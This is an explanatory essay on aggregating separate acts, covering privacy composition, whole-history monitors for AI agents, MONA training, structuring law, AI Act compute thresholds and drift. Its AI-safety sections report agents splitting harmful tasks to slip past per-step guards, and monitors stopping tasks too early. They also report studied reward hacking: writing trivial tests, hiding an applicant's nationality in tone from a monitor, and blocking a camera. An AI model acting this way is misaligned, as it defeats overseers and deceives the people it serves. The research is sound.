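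Publishing approximate counts instead of exact ones fails to protect people's data if enough counts are published, as Dinur and Nissim showed in 2003. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) explain the result in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*. For example, a database might record whether each of 100 people has a certain condition. An attacker who knows everything else about them asks how many people in each possible group have the condition, and each answer is off by less than 5. The attacker can then pick any list of guesses, one per person, that fits all the answers, and it will be wrong about at most 20 people.

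To see why, suppose the list were wrong about 21 people. At least 11 of the mistakes must go in the same direction, so say that 11 people have the condition and the list marks them all as healthy. One of the attacker's questions was about exactly those 11 people. The true count is 11, so the published answer was above 6. The count from the list is 0, which is more than 5 away from that answer, so the list doesn't fit after all.

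The attacker therefore gets at least 80 people right, while tossing a coin for each would get about 50. (If only one person in 100 had the condition, answering "no" for everyone would get 99 right.) But 100 people can form about 10³⁰ groups, too many to ask about.

Dinur and Nissim also found a practical version. It needs only a number of random groups proportional to the number of people, and a standard optimisation method then finds the guesses quickly. But the answers have to be more accurate, with errors well below the square root of the number of people. For a database of a million people, this means errors well below 1,000, or 0.1%. According to Cohen and colleagues, the US Census Bureau showed in 2018 that reconstruction works in practice, which led it to adopt differential privacy for data from the 2020 census.

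Preventing an attacker from reconstructing a database doesn't guarantee privacy. A database could answer every question from a random half of its records. The answers would be roughly right, and the attacker would have to guess about the other half, but the answers could still reveal everything about the people in the half that was used.

### Adding up the loss of privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much one person's record can affect an answer. Take two databases, *x* and *x′*, that differ in a single record. A randomised way of answering, *M*, is ε-differentially private if for every possible answer *y*

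$$\Pr[M(x)=y] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')=y]$$

With ε = 0.1, changing one record makes any given answer at most about 10.5% more likely. For a count, the database can achieve this by adding random noise that shifts the result up or down by an average of 10 people.

If the noise in each answer is independent, the probabilities multiply, and so do the factors that limit them. For 100 answers at 0.1 each,

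$$(e^{0.1})^{100} = e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$$

The total ε is therefore 10. This rule, *basic composition*, says that the ε values of separate answers add up.

Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that you have a certain disease, and other people's records give no clue about it. One answer with an ε of 0.1 could raise that estimate to 1.1 in 1,000 at most. A hundred such answers, with a total ε of 10, could raise it to about 96%. To keep the total at 1, the database would have to give each of the hundred answers an ε of 0.01, which means adding noise that changes each count by an average of 100 people. That much noise would make a count of 50 people useless, though it would hardly affect a count of a million.

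As Steinke shows, basic composition can't be improved without relaxing the definition. But the worst case is absurdly unlikely, because the noise would have to go in the same direction in every answer, which for 100 answers has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. Smith (2025), in *Advanced Composition*, explains what happens under a relaxed definition that allows for a small failure probability δ. The total then grows only with the square root of the number of answers, at least while ε is small. The standard formula for *k* answers is

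$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)} + k\,\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

For 100 answers at 0.1 and a δ of one in a million, this gives about 6.3 instead of 10.

Several features make privacy loss countable. It is measured in the same unit for every kind of question, and it limits what anyone can infer from an answer, whatever else they know or find out later. There is a proof of how the losses combine, and adjusting the noise in each answer sets the loss from it.

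This accounting also shows that the employer's exact counts were never harmless. An exact count has no finite ε, because changing one relevant record makes the published number impossible, not just less likely. If two answers each reveal nothing and their noise is independent, they also reveal nothing together. Without independence, they can reveal something together. For example, if a database published a random number, and later a count with the same number added, anyone could find the count by subtracting the first number from the second.

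No such rule applies to drugs A and B. Each is harmless alone, but the combination is dangerous, so no budget for separate doses can account for it. Someone has to know that this particular pair is dangerous. Most harmful combinations of actions resemble the drugs more than the database.

Differential privacy also handles the case where one person splits queries across several accounts. The privacy budget can be attached to the data rather than to the person asking, so it doesn't matter whether two accounts have the same owner. If a hospital and an employer hold data on the same people and each limits its total privacy loss to 1, the combined loss is at most 2, even if they never coordinate. But this bound rises with each additional organisation that holds such data, and nobody limits how many there are.

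### Monitors that use the whole history

AI agents have completed harmful tasks by carrying out parts that each looked harmless. In tests reported in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026), three guard models rated about 97% of such parts benign. A defence has to judge the parts together, but according to *AgentTrust* (2026), most guardrails in production still judge each tool call separately.

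The shortest history a monitor can usefully judge is that of a single task. *PASTABench* tested 16 language models, all now well behind the best models, as monitors that read everything in the task so far and decide after each turn whether to stop the agent. The best of the 16, GPT-4o, stopped the agent at the right time and correctly identified the risk in 40.7% of tasks. On average, the models stopped 46.6% of tasks too early, before any sign of risk, and only 0.4% too late. All 1,139 tasks turn dangerous at some point, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate for harmless tasks. But a monitor that stops tasks before any sign of risk would presumably stop many harmless ones too.

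Some models seemed to react to alarming words. When the researchers replaced words such as "knife" and "steam" with neutral ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped at the right time in 115 of the roughly 730 tasks it had previously stopped too early. The same change helped QwQ-32B, a smaller open-weight model, in only 27 of about 700.

Training a model as a guard seems to reduce an agent's usefulness less. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such a guard in *StepGuard*, using pairs of histories that were identical up to a risky step, where one agent acted safely and the other unsafely. The guard can check an action before it runs or audit a finished task. On two sets of simulated attacks on agents, it reduced the attackers' success rate by 77.3% compared with having no guard, and lowered the agents' performance on their proper tasks by 2.8 percentage points. However, because the training pairs differ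 at a single risky step, they teach the guard to recognise an action that is dangerous in its context. It isn't clear how well this carries over to a harmful sequence with no such step.

Reading the whole history at every step also takes a lot of computation. *AgentTrust* notes that a typical session with a coding agent grows past 100,000 tokens (pieces of words). If a session reaches that length in 100 equal steps, a monitor that rereads everything at each step processes about 5 million tokens, roughly 50 times the session's length. *AgentTrust* saves its earlier results and, where possible, evaluates only what has changed. This takes much less computation, but a monitor that works this way may overlook an early detail that becomes important only later.

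A task may also be one of many from the same user. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that keeps up to 30 of each account's most suspicious requests and has a language model judge them together. Their detection score is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 when judging requests separately to 0.86 when judging accounts. With a smaller model trained for the purpose, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The defence needs only one extra model call per request. But false alarms could still rise sharply under some conditions, and the defence works only if the provider can trace all of a user's requests to that user.

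In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption and compare activity across accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives every request a suspicion score. The system then groups each request with similar ones from other users, and when a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the group's most suspicious requests together. Few requests reach this stage, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

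Simulated attacks were hidden among harmless conversations. With ten times as much harmless traffic as harmful, the system caught 81–87% of attacks and wrongly refused 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations, while a monitor that judged one transcript at a time caught 75% and wrongly refused 2.7%. With a hundred times as much, the system caught 66% of attacks and the single-transcript monitor caught 55%, each with false alarms in about 1.5% of harmless conversations.

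A false-alarm rate of 1.5% is still high. One test stream contained 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, so this rate would mean about 400 wrongful refusals. A service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse about 15,000 of them daily. Harmful conversations would probably also make up a much smaller share than in the tests. The system might be more useful for choosing which conversations people should review than for refusing requests automatically.

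Six people with full access to the system then spent two months trying to defeat it, and Brown, Bhargav and colleagues used what they learned to improve it. The system also caught ordinary attempts to talk a model out of its rules, because people often try several variants from different accounts. The researchers say that the monitor doesn't solve the problem and that a determined attacker can still hide evidence from it. It also covers only one provider's traffic, so it misses any steps an attacker carries out through other providers.

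### Training an agent one step at a time

While monitors are meant to detect harmful sequences, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) aims to remove an agent's reason for learning them. The paper addresses *reward hacking*, in which an AI system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In a multi-step hack, the high reward requires at least two steps and no single step is enough, so an overseer who looks at each step separately may see nothing wrong.

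Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its current reward plus its later rewards, usually discounted:

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

If a strange action at step 1 makes a large reward possible at step 5, training reinforces the strange action, whether or not anyone understands it. MONA (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") counts only the current step:

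$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

The reservoir planner also ignored everything after a certain date, and it sold the town's drinking water. In MONA, the approval term works against that kind of neglect, much as a terminal value does. The approval term is based on an overseer's forecast rather than on what later happens, so an agent gains nothing at step 1 by secretly preparing a hack for step 5.

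Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In two of them, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash performed a task in two steps. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also influenced training on the first step.

In the coding setting, the model wrote tests for a program, then the program itself. It earned one reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they were thorough, and another for code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests it had never seen. Training with MONA produced better code, although the measured reward was lower.

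In the loan setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to pass the information on through its tone. It described the same finances more negatively if the applicant was English than if she was Welsh, and its decisions changed accordingly. With MONA, changing the nationality had no such effect, and the model scored about as well as is possible without that information. (The monitor turned out to matter little. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone.)

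In the remaining setting, a simple grid, an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the task once it detected a box going in. An agent trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, earning the reward twice. With MONA, it pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the one-step agent became less reliable, but they could still find a somewhat longer horizon at which the agent did the task without cheating.

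MONA can reduce performance, because an agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move that AlphaGo made in the board game Go, which top players at first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have found it. The three experiments don't measure this loss, since the extra reward that agents missed out on under MONA came from cheating. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems that existed then, whose potential for harm they considered limited. They developed it for much more capable ones.

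The method also depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan setting, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model would make from the rewritten text. The hidden signals came back, because tone that influenced the copy earned more approval. An overseer who waits to see the outcome of a step before approving it restores the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

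MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the coding setting, the model could have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Each step must therefore be small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and too small to do unacceptable harm by itself. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this could severely restrict a very capable system.

Harmful sequences can also arise without any incentive to produce them. If an overseer approves drug A on Monday and drug B on Tuesday without looking at Monday's prescription, MONA will reinforce both, even if the drugs are harmful together.

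## Rules that add up separate acts

People evaded limits by dividing a large act into small ones long before AI agents existed. In politics this is called *salami tactics*. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed in the late 1940s that he beat his rivals by getting them to abandon ever-larger parts of their own party, like slices of a sausage. The law usually responds with an *aggregation rule*, which adds separate acts together before comparing the total with a limit.

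### Why nobody stops the first slice

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling suggests that a child must have invented the tactic. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades about, going slightly deeper each time. No single step seems worth an argument, and before long the child is swimming.

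Schelling was writing about promises between states, such as a promise to defend a border. Nobody can define such a promise in every detail, and no government goes to war because a few drunken soldiers have strayed across the line. Some intrusions are therefore too small to bring a response, and an intruder can start with one of those. If the other side objects, the intruder calls the incident a mistake and withdraws. Otherwise the incident sets a precedent, and the next one can be larger.

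Some invented numbers show why the defender's position is so awkward. Suppose a territory is worth 10 units, an intruder can take it in ten equal slices, and resisting costs 5 units. Resisting prevents further losses but doesn't recover earlier ones. If the first incursion is the start of a campaign, resisting it saves 10 units. If it is an isolated incident, resisting saves only 1. With a probability *q* that it is a campaign, resisting is worthwhile on average only if

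$$10q + (1-q) > 5$$

This requires *q* to be above 4/9 (about 44%), and after one small incident the defender may reasonably put it lower. After six slices the defender has no doubt, but only 4 units remain to save, so it would lose more by resisting than it would gain.

Schelling points out that salami tactics sometimes fail, and thinks a reputation for occasionally overreacting may help the defender. If the defender has only a 10% chance of responding to each slice, the chance of taking ten slices without a response is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. It would be wrong for a legal system to punish people at random for trivial acts, but it can announce in advance which acts it will count together and what total it will tolerate. Then nobody has to decide whether each act is serious enough on its own to justify a response.

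### Cash reports and the crime of structuring

The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 lets the Treasury require reports on cash transactions. The Treasury requires banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000, so a customer with $18,000 could avoid a report by making two deposits of $9,000.

*Aggregation*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), closes part of this gap. A bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all its domestic branches are counted together. Weekend deposits count as Monday's, so deposits of $4,000 each on Saturday, Sunday and Monday lead to a report. Cash in and cash out are totaled separately, so a deposit of $6,000 and a withdrawal of $6,000 do not lead to a report. According to FINRA, which oversees US brokers,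 the same-day rule began as an instruction on the reporting form, and the Treasury later moved it into the regulations.

A customer could still spread the deposits over several days or several banks, so in 1986 Congress made *structuring* a crime. Structuring means breaking up a transaction to avoid a report, whether at one bank or many, and the offence has no time window. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* gives the maximum sentence as five years, or ten if the structuring accompanies another crime or belongs to a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. That $100,000 threshold itself adds up separate acts.

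In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how much a person must know to be guilty. In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a Nevada casino and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino said it had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque. It lent him a limousine and an employee to visit local banks, which had to make the same reports. Ratzlaf and his wife bought cheques for $9,500 each. When a bank told them that buying two cheques together would require a report, they cancelled the purchase. They paid off $76,000 this way, and prosecutors never alleged that the cash came from crime.

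Ratzlaf admitted splitting the money to avoid the reports. But the statute punished only those who broke it "willfully", and the Court held, five to four, that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. The majority didn't think this was obvious to everyone. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide money from a former spouse.

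The majority also noted that the law allows people to split other transactions. In 1873 the Court had said a person could pay a $20 debt with two $10 cheques to avoid a two-cent stamp duty on cheques of $20 or more. In 1994 many taxpayers gave someone $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day, because the limit on unreported gifts applied separately to each calendar year.

The dissenting judges replied that nobody structures cash by accident. To be guilty, a person must already know about the reporting rule and be trying to keep information from the government, which the judges thought was wrongful enough. Ten of the eleven federal appeals courts that had considered the question had agreed.

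The U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring* describes how prosecutors had to abandon many pending cases after the Ratzlaf ruling because investigators had not collected evidence of what the defendants knew about the law. In September 1994, eight months after the decision, Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offence. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant meant to avoid the report. Both Ratzlaf's conduct and that of the shopkeeper who feared an audit would be crimes today.

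### Five deposits of $9,000

Suppose a customer has $45,000 in cash and deposits $9,000 a day from Monday to Friday to avoid a report. A busy restaurant really does take $9,000 in cash every day and deposits it each evening. During that week, the two sets of deposits are identical. Compare the daily rule with an invented rule that reports any customer whose deposits over 30 days exceed $40,000, and with a rule based on purpose:

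| Rule | Customer splitting $45,000 | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| More than $10,000 in a day | No report | No report |
| More than $40,000 in 30 days | Report on Friday | Report on Friday |
| Purpose of avoiding a report | Offence | No offence |

The daily rule misses the customer, who could deposit almost $2.5 million over a year of 250 business days without a report. The 30-day rule lowers this to about $490,000, but it also catches the restaurant, whose total reaches nearly $200,000 in a full month and stays far above the limit as long as business is good. If there are 100 such restaurants for every person splitting deposits, 99% of the customers reported will be honest.

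The purpose rule gives the right answer in both cases if someone can establish the purpose. The restaurant can produce its till receipts. Its takings also vary, so some deposits would probably be $7,500 and others $11,000, whereas a person avoiding reports never goes above the limit. Banks must separately report activity of $5,000 or more if they suspect it is meant to avoid the reporting rules, which can help investigators notice the pattern. But this relies on someone's judgement, whereas applying the 30-day rule only requires adding up the amounts.

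Regulators can also lower the threshold. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, now requires some money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 (Blankenship, 2026, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*). Someone who wanted to move $45,000 through them in unreported amounts would need at least 46 transactions instead of five. But the businesses also have to report everyone who sends $1,000 in cash home to their family.

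US regulations require a report when cash crossing the border totals more than $10,000 in one calendar day, or over any number of days if the person is trying to avoid the report, according to the definition reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1010*. Ordinary travellers therefore need to track only each day's total.

### Splitting a project to avoid an assessment

Developers can split projects in much the same way. European law requires an environmental assessment before certain large projects go ahead, and lets member states set size thresholds for some of them. A company that wants to build 300 houses where the threshold is 200 could apply to build 150, and then apply to build the other 150.

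The European Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *Commission v Ireland* in 1999. Ireland required an assessment for new forests of more than 200 hectares. To prevent applicants from splitting projects, it also counted any adjacent land planted by or for the same applicant in the previous three years. But the Court pointed out that different developers could still plant next to each other without an assessment if each stayed within the limit. Five neighbours with 199 hectares each could cover almost 1,000 hectares. Ireland had required no assessments for peat extraction, although small mechanised operations were steadily destroying valuable bogs.

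The Court ruled against Ireland. It held that developers must not be able to defeat the purpose of the law by splitting projects, and that a state can't ignore the cumulative effect of several projects if this lets them all escape assessment. This applied even if the neighbours hadn't coordinated, because their combined effect on the landscape was the same either way.

European law now lists cumulation with other existing or approved projects among the factors authorities consider when deciding whether a smaller project needs an assessment. This is more flexible than a fixed total, but it puts the burden on whoever comes last. If five neighbours plant in turn, the first one's planting is considered alone, while the fifth may have to pay to assess a landscape that the other four have already changed.

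The US Supreme Court took a narrower view of what counts as one project in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). It held that the agency reviewing a planned 88-mile railway, which would carry crude oil out of Utah, did not have to assess the additional drilling and refining that the line might encourage, because these were separate projects. The ruling makes reviews shorter and more predictable, but it leaves the combined effect to other agencies, which may each review only their own part.

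### The choices behind every total

Most of these rules have the same form. If act *i* takes place at time tᵢ and has size xᵢ, the rule takes effect at time *t* when

$$\sum_{i \in A,\; t-W < t_i \le t} w_i x_i > L$$

Here *A* is the set of acts that count, *W* is the length of the window, wᵢ is the weight of each act, and *L* is the limit. Whoever writes the rule must choose all four, and each choice leaves a different way to evade the rule.

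*A* covers both the kind of act and the people responsible. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) makes businesses add together instalments for a single purchase, along with payments for related purchases, so four cash instalments of $7,500 for a car count as $30,000. Ratzlaf later gave three other people cash to buy more cheques. The same-day rule covers helpers like these by counting transactions "on behalf of" a person.

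Transactions are harder to add up when they are spread across companies. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation* discusses an owner of three incorporated businesses, each with its own tax number and accounts, who regularly used money from one to pay the expenses of the others. FinCEN generally treats separate companies as separate persons unless facts like these show that they don't operate independently. Adding up the transactions of all companies with a common owner would be simpler, but it would trigger reports on many ordinary groups of shops.

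The length of the window determines how long an evader has to wait. A sliding window at least prevents the trick with the gifts, in which two payments a day apart fell into different calendar years. No window is long enough for harm that never clears, like the mercury in the lake.

Weights matter when the acts differ in seriousness. In Britain, a minor speeding offence adds three points to a driver's record and using a phone at the wheel adds six. A driver who collects 12 points within three years normally loses their licence. If every offence added the same number of points, the limit would be too strict for minor offences or too lenient for serious ones. But no choice of weights would catch a combination like drugs A and B.

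Intent doesn't appear in the formula, and whether to add it depends on what the limit is for. The $10,000 threshold for deposits exists to give investigators information, and a deposit just above it does no more damage than one just below. It therefore makes sense to treat someone who deliberately avoids the threshold differently from a restaurant whose deposits happen to fall below it. Mercury, however, harms fish whatever the factory intended, so a rule that counted only discharges deliberately split to stay under the limit would miss most of the damage. When harm depends on the total, a test of intent can usefully supplement a limit but can't replace it.

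### Burden, privacy and innocent people

Banks have long complained about the cost of reporting. The $10,000 threshold dates from the early 1970s and would be roughly $80,000 today if it had risen with consumer prices, so inflation has made the rule much stricter. In September 2026 PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported that the Treasury was considering higher thresholds and might account for how long a bank has known a customer. Both changes would spare many honest businesses, but a launderer could buy a business with a long banking history.

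A more basic difficulty is that adding up acts requires recording them and linking them to people. A 30-day total requires a month of records on every customer, including those who never come near the limit, and a total across all banks would require a shared database. When the Supreme Court upheld the reporting law in 1974, Justice Lewis Powell voted with the majority but warned that a significant extension of the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions. Lowering the threshold to $1,000 looks like that kind of extension, even if it applies only to some businesses in two states.

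A bank could limit the intrusion by keeping a running total for each customer and deleting the details after the window closes, or by sharing only the fact that a total had passed a limit. But it would still have to know that two accounts belong to the same person. Monitoring for harmful activity by AI agents across several accounts involves the same tradeoff between protecting privacy and detecting links between accounts.

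The third complaint, that aggregation catches innocent people, has less force when the only consequence is an extra report, which the restaurant owner in the example would hardly notice. The complaint is much more serious when the consequence is prison or losing the money. US law therefore seems right to trigger a report with a mechanical total but require proof of purpose for a criminal conviction.

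The majority in *Ratzlaf* noted that Congress had allowed the government to seize structured money in civil proceedings without proving willfulness. An owner could therefore lose legally earned money without a criminal conviction. In 2019 Congress limited the Internal Revenue Service to seizing structured money that came from an illegal source or that the owner had structured to conceal another crime.

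### Adding up computing power in EU law

Some AI laws also add up the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers). Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ operations, unless its provider can rebut this. The provider must then report serious incidents and assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which include serious effects on public health or security. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that the Commission has been able to impose fines for breaching the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

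The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that providers should generally add up all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, such as the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of non-public training data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it should include the computation used to generate all 100. When developers merge models or start from existing weights (the numbers a model learns in training), they should also include the computation used to produce those weights.

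A provider therefore can't stay below the threshold by training in stages. Suppose the main run takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations and each later update takes 6 × 10²³. The first update brings the total to 9.6 × 10²⁴ and the second to 1.02 × 10²⁵, so the model crosses the threshold. The Commission asks providers to track the total throughout a model's life and to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will. It treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as work on the same model, so a new version number doesn't restart the count.

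Providers needn't count toward the total any computation used for evaluations, failed experiments, or training a larger *parent model* whose outputs are used to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A small model can therefore gain much of a large one's ability while its total includes little of the computation that produced that ability. The Commission acknowledges that training computation is an imperfect proxy for capability.

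### When someone else modifies the model

When a company further trains another company's finished model, the Commission regards it as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The company's obligations as a provider of a general-purpose model then cover only the modification, but if the original posed systemic risk, the company also takes on the duties that apply to such models.

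The guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications are added together. The one-third test refers to "the modification", in the singular, and neither the section on modifiers nor the instructions for estimating computation explains how to treat a series of them. A company planning a modification using 40% of the original computation might therefore try to split it into two of 20% each. Although the one-third test doesn't require it, the Commission would probably treat these as one, since its basic criterion is a significant change and it promises to assess each case individually.

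A chain of different companies is harder to deal with. Suppose a model takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Five companies then modify it in turn, each using 30% as much computation as had gone into the version it received. No company exceeds one third, but the final model embodies

$$3 \times 10^{24} \times 1.3^5 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. Because computation behind existing weights counts, this seems to take the model over the threshold for systemic risk. It isn't clear which of the companies would have to notify the Commission. The position resembles that of the Irish landowners, who each stayed below 200 hectares. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

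The test also depends on how much computation was used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, a third is 3.3 × 10²⁵, so a company could use three times the systemic-risk threshold on a modification without becoming the provider. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, a fixed limit of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ applies to models with systemic risk, which is ten times lower in this example. The Commission says that few modifications currently reach the one-third mark and that its approach may change.

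For high-risk AI systems, unlike general-purpose models, the test under the AI Act is the nature of the change rather than the fraction of computation used. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) says that someone whose modification makes a system high-risk may become its new provider. It adds that the intended purpose and risk level of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to determine. A test based on the result of a change is therefore harder to evade by splitting the work, but it is also harder to apply.

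### California's SB 53

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law has no one-third test, so a developer that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning has exceeded the threshold.

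The law limits whose computation counts. It defines a *frontier developer* as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to meet the threshold. If five unrelated companies each spend 3 × 10²⁵ operations on the same model in turn, the total is 1.5 × 10²⁶, but all five may fall outside the definition.

SB 53 adds up computation but doesn't add up harm across separate incidents. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If a model contributed to a hundred separate incidents with ten deaths each, 1,000 people would die without any incident reaching the threshold.

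## Drift through a series of acceptable changes

Aggregation rules need a fixed limit, which many safety decisions don't have. An airline that wants to service a part less often, or a company that wants to release an updated AI model, may have to show only that the change is acceptable compared with current practice. The change then becomes current practice, and people compare the next change with it. *Drift* is movement towards danger through a series of changes, each of which looked acceptable compared with the state before it.

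### Moving and fixed reference points

Write *D*(s, s′) for the distance between two states, in whatever unit matters for safety. A rule with a *moving reference point* limits each change:

$$D(s_{t-1},s_t) \le d \quad \text{for every } t$$

After *n* changes, the system can be as far from its start as

$$D(s_0,s_n) = nd$$

If a rule measures each change from the state just before it, a system drifts furthest from its starting point when every change goes in the same direction. If the rule limits each change to a percentage, the distance grows faster because the changes compound. Twenty-five changes that each raise a risk by 10% multiply it by 10.8. A rule with a *fixed reference point* requires *D*(s₀, sₜ) ≤ *R* for every *t*, so the distance *D* between the starting state s₀ and the state sₜ after *t* changes stays within *R*, however many changes there are.

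Changes in random directions mostly cancel out. If each change is equally likely to move the system one unit towards danger or one unit away, the system will typically be about 10 units from its start after 100 changes. If 60% of the changes go towards danger, it will be about 20 units closer to danger on average. After 10,000 changes, these distances are about 100 and 2,000 units. In the long run, a slight but steady bias therefore matters far more than random variation.

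A moving reference point is harmless if no change is allowed to increase the danger at all. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) mentions a principle of this kind in European transport regulation, under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But nobody can measure danger exactly, and any allowance for measurement error lets small increases through.

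### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) invented a case that tests whether anything is wrong with comparing each step only with the one before, if every step really is an improvement. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting, and he can never permanently go back down. He gets $10,000 for each move in the version that The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009) describes. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the highest ones are excruciating.

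At every setting he prefers the next one, because it feels the same and pays $10,000. After about 19 years he has $10 million and would gladly return it all to go back to 0. His preferences are circular, which violates the standard theory of rational choice.

One reply is that he must be misjudging some of the steps. If the pain from all the steps together outweighs $10 million, then the pain added by the average step outweighs $10,000, even though he can't feel the difference. This assumes, as Parfit did, that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. But even if that is right, he can't find the bad steps by comparing neighbouring settings.

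Quinn's own solution was for the self-torturer to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. But if he chose 200, then when he gets there 201 still looks better, so he seems to have a reason to change his mind. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, therefore considers when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that every advance satisfies the man's preferences better than staying put, but argues that advancing is sometimes not what he ought to do.

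Quinn's solution seems right for practical purposes. Although 201 would have been just as good a place to stop, stopping at 200 costs the man at most $10,000, while having no stopping point leads to agony. The puzzle also shows that drift doesn't require ignorance. In Quinn's version, the man can try out all the settings every week before deciding, so he knows exactly where he is heading.

### Pressure towards the boundary

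In a workplace, the steady pressure is to save money and effort. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictures work as a point moving within a space that has three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the workload becomes intolerable, or the work becomes unsafe. People constantly vary how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Management pushes them away from bankruptcy, and their own wish to save effort pushes them away from an intolerable workload, so they tend to move towards the safety boundary.

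The first two boundaries are easier to notice because people see costs and feel tired every day. They may get no sign that they are nearing the safety boundary, especially in a system with several layers of protection. If an accident requires three independent safeguards to fail, each with a probability of 1%, the chance of an accident is one in a million. When one safeguard lapses, the chance rises to one in 10,000, but nothing visible happens. Someone who then skips a second safeguard, believing that the other two work, raises the chance to one in 100.

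Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate departments and companies had made decisions about equipment, cargo, passenger numbers, berths and schedules, and none of them could easily see how these decisions combined. Rasmussen concludes that if the final mistake had not happened, another would probably have caused an accident later.

He doubts two common remedies. When engineers add a safety margin, people tend to adapt and use it up. Safety campaigns push work back from the boundary, but only while they continue. He thinks it more promising to show people where the boundary is and let them learn to work near it.

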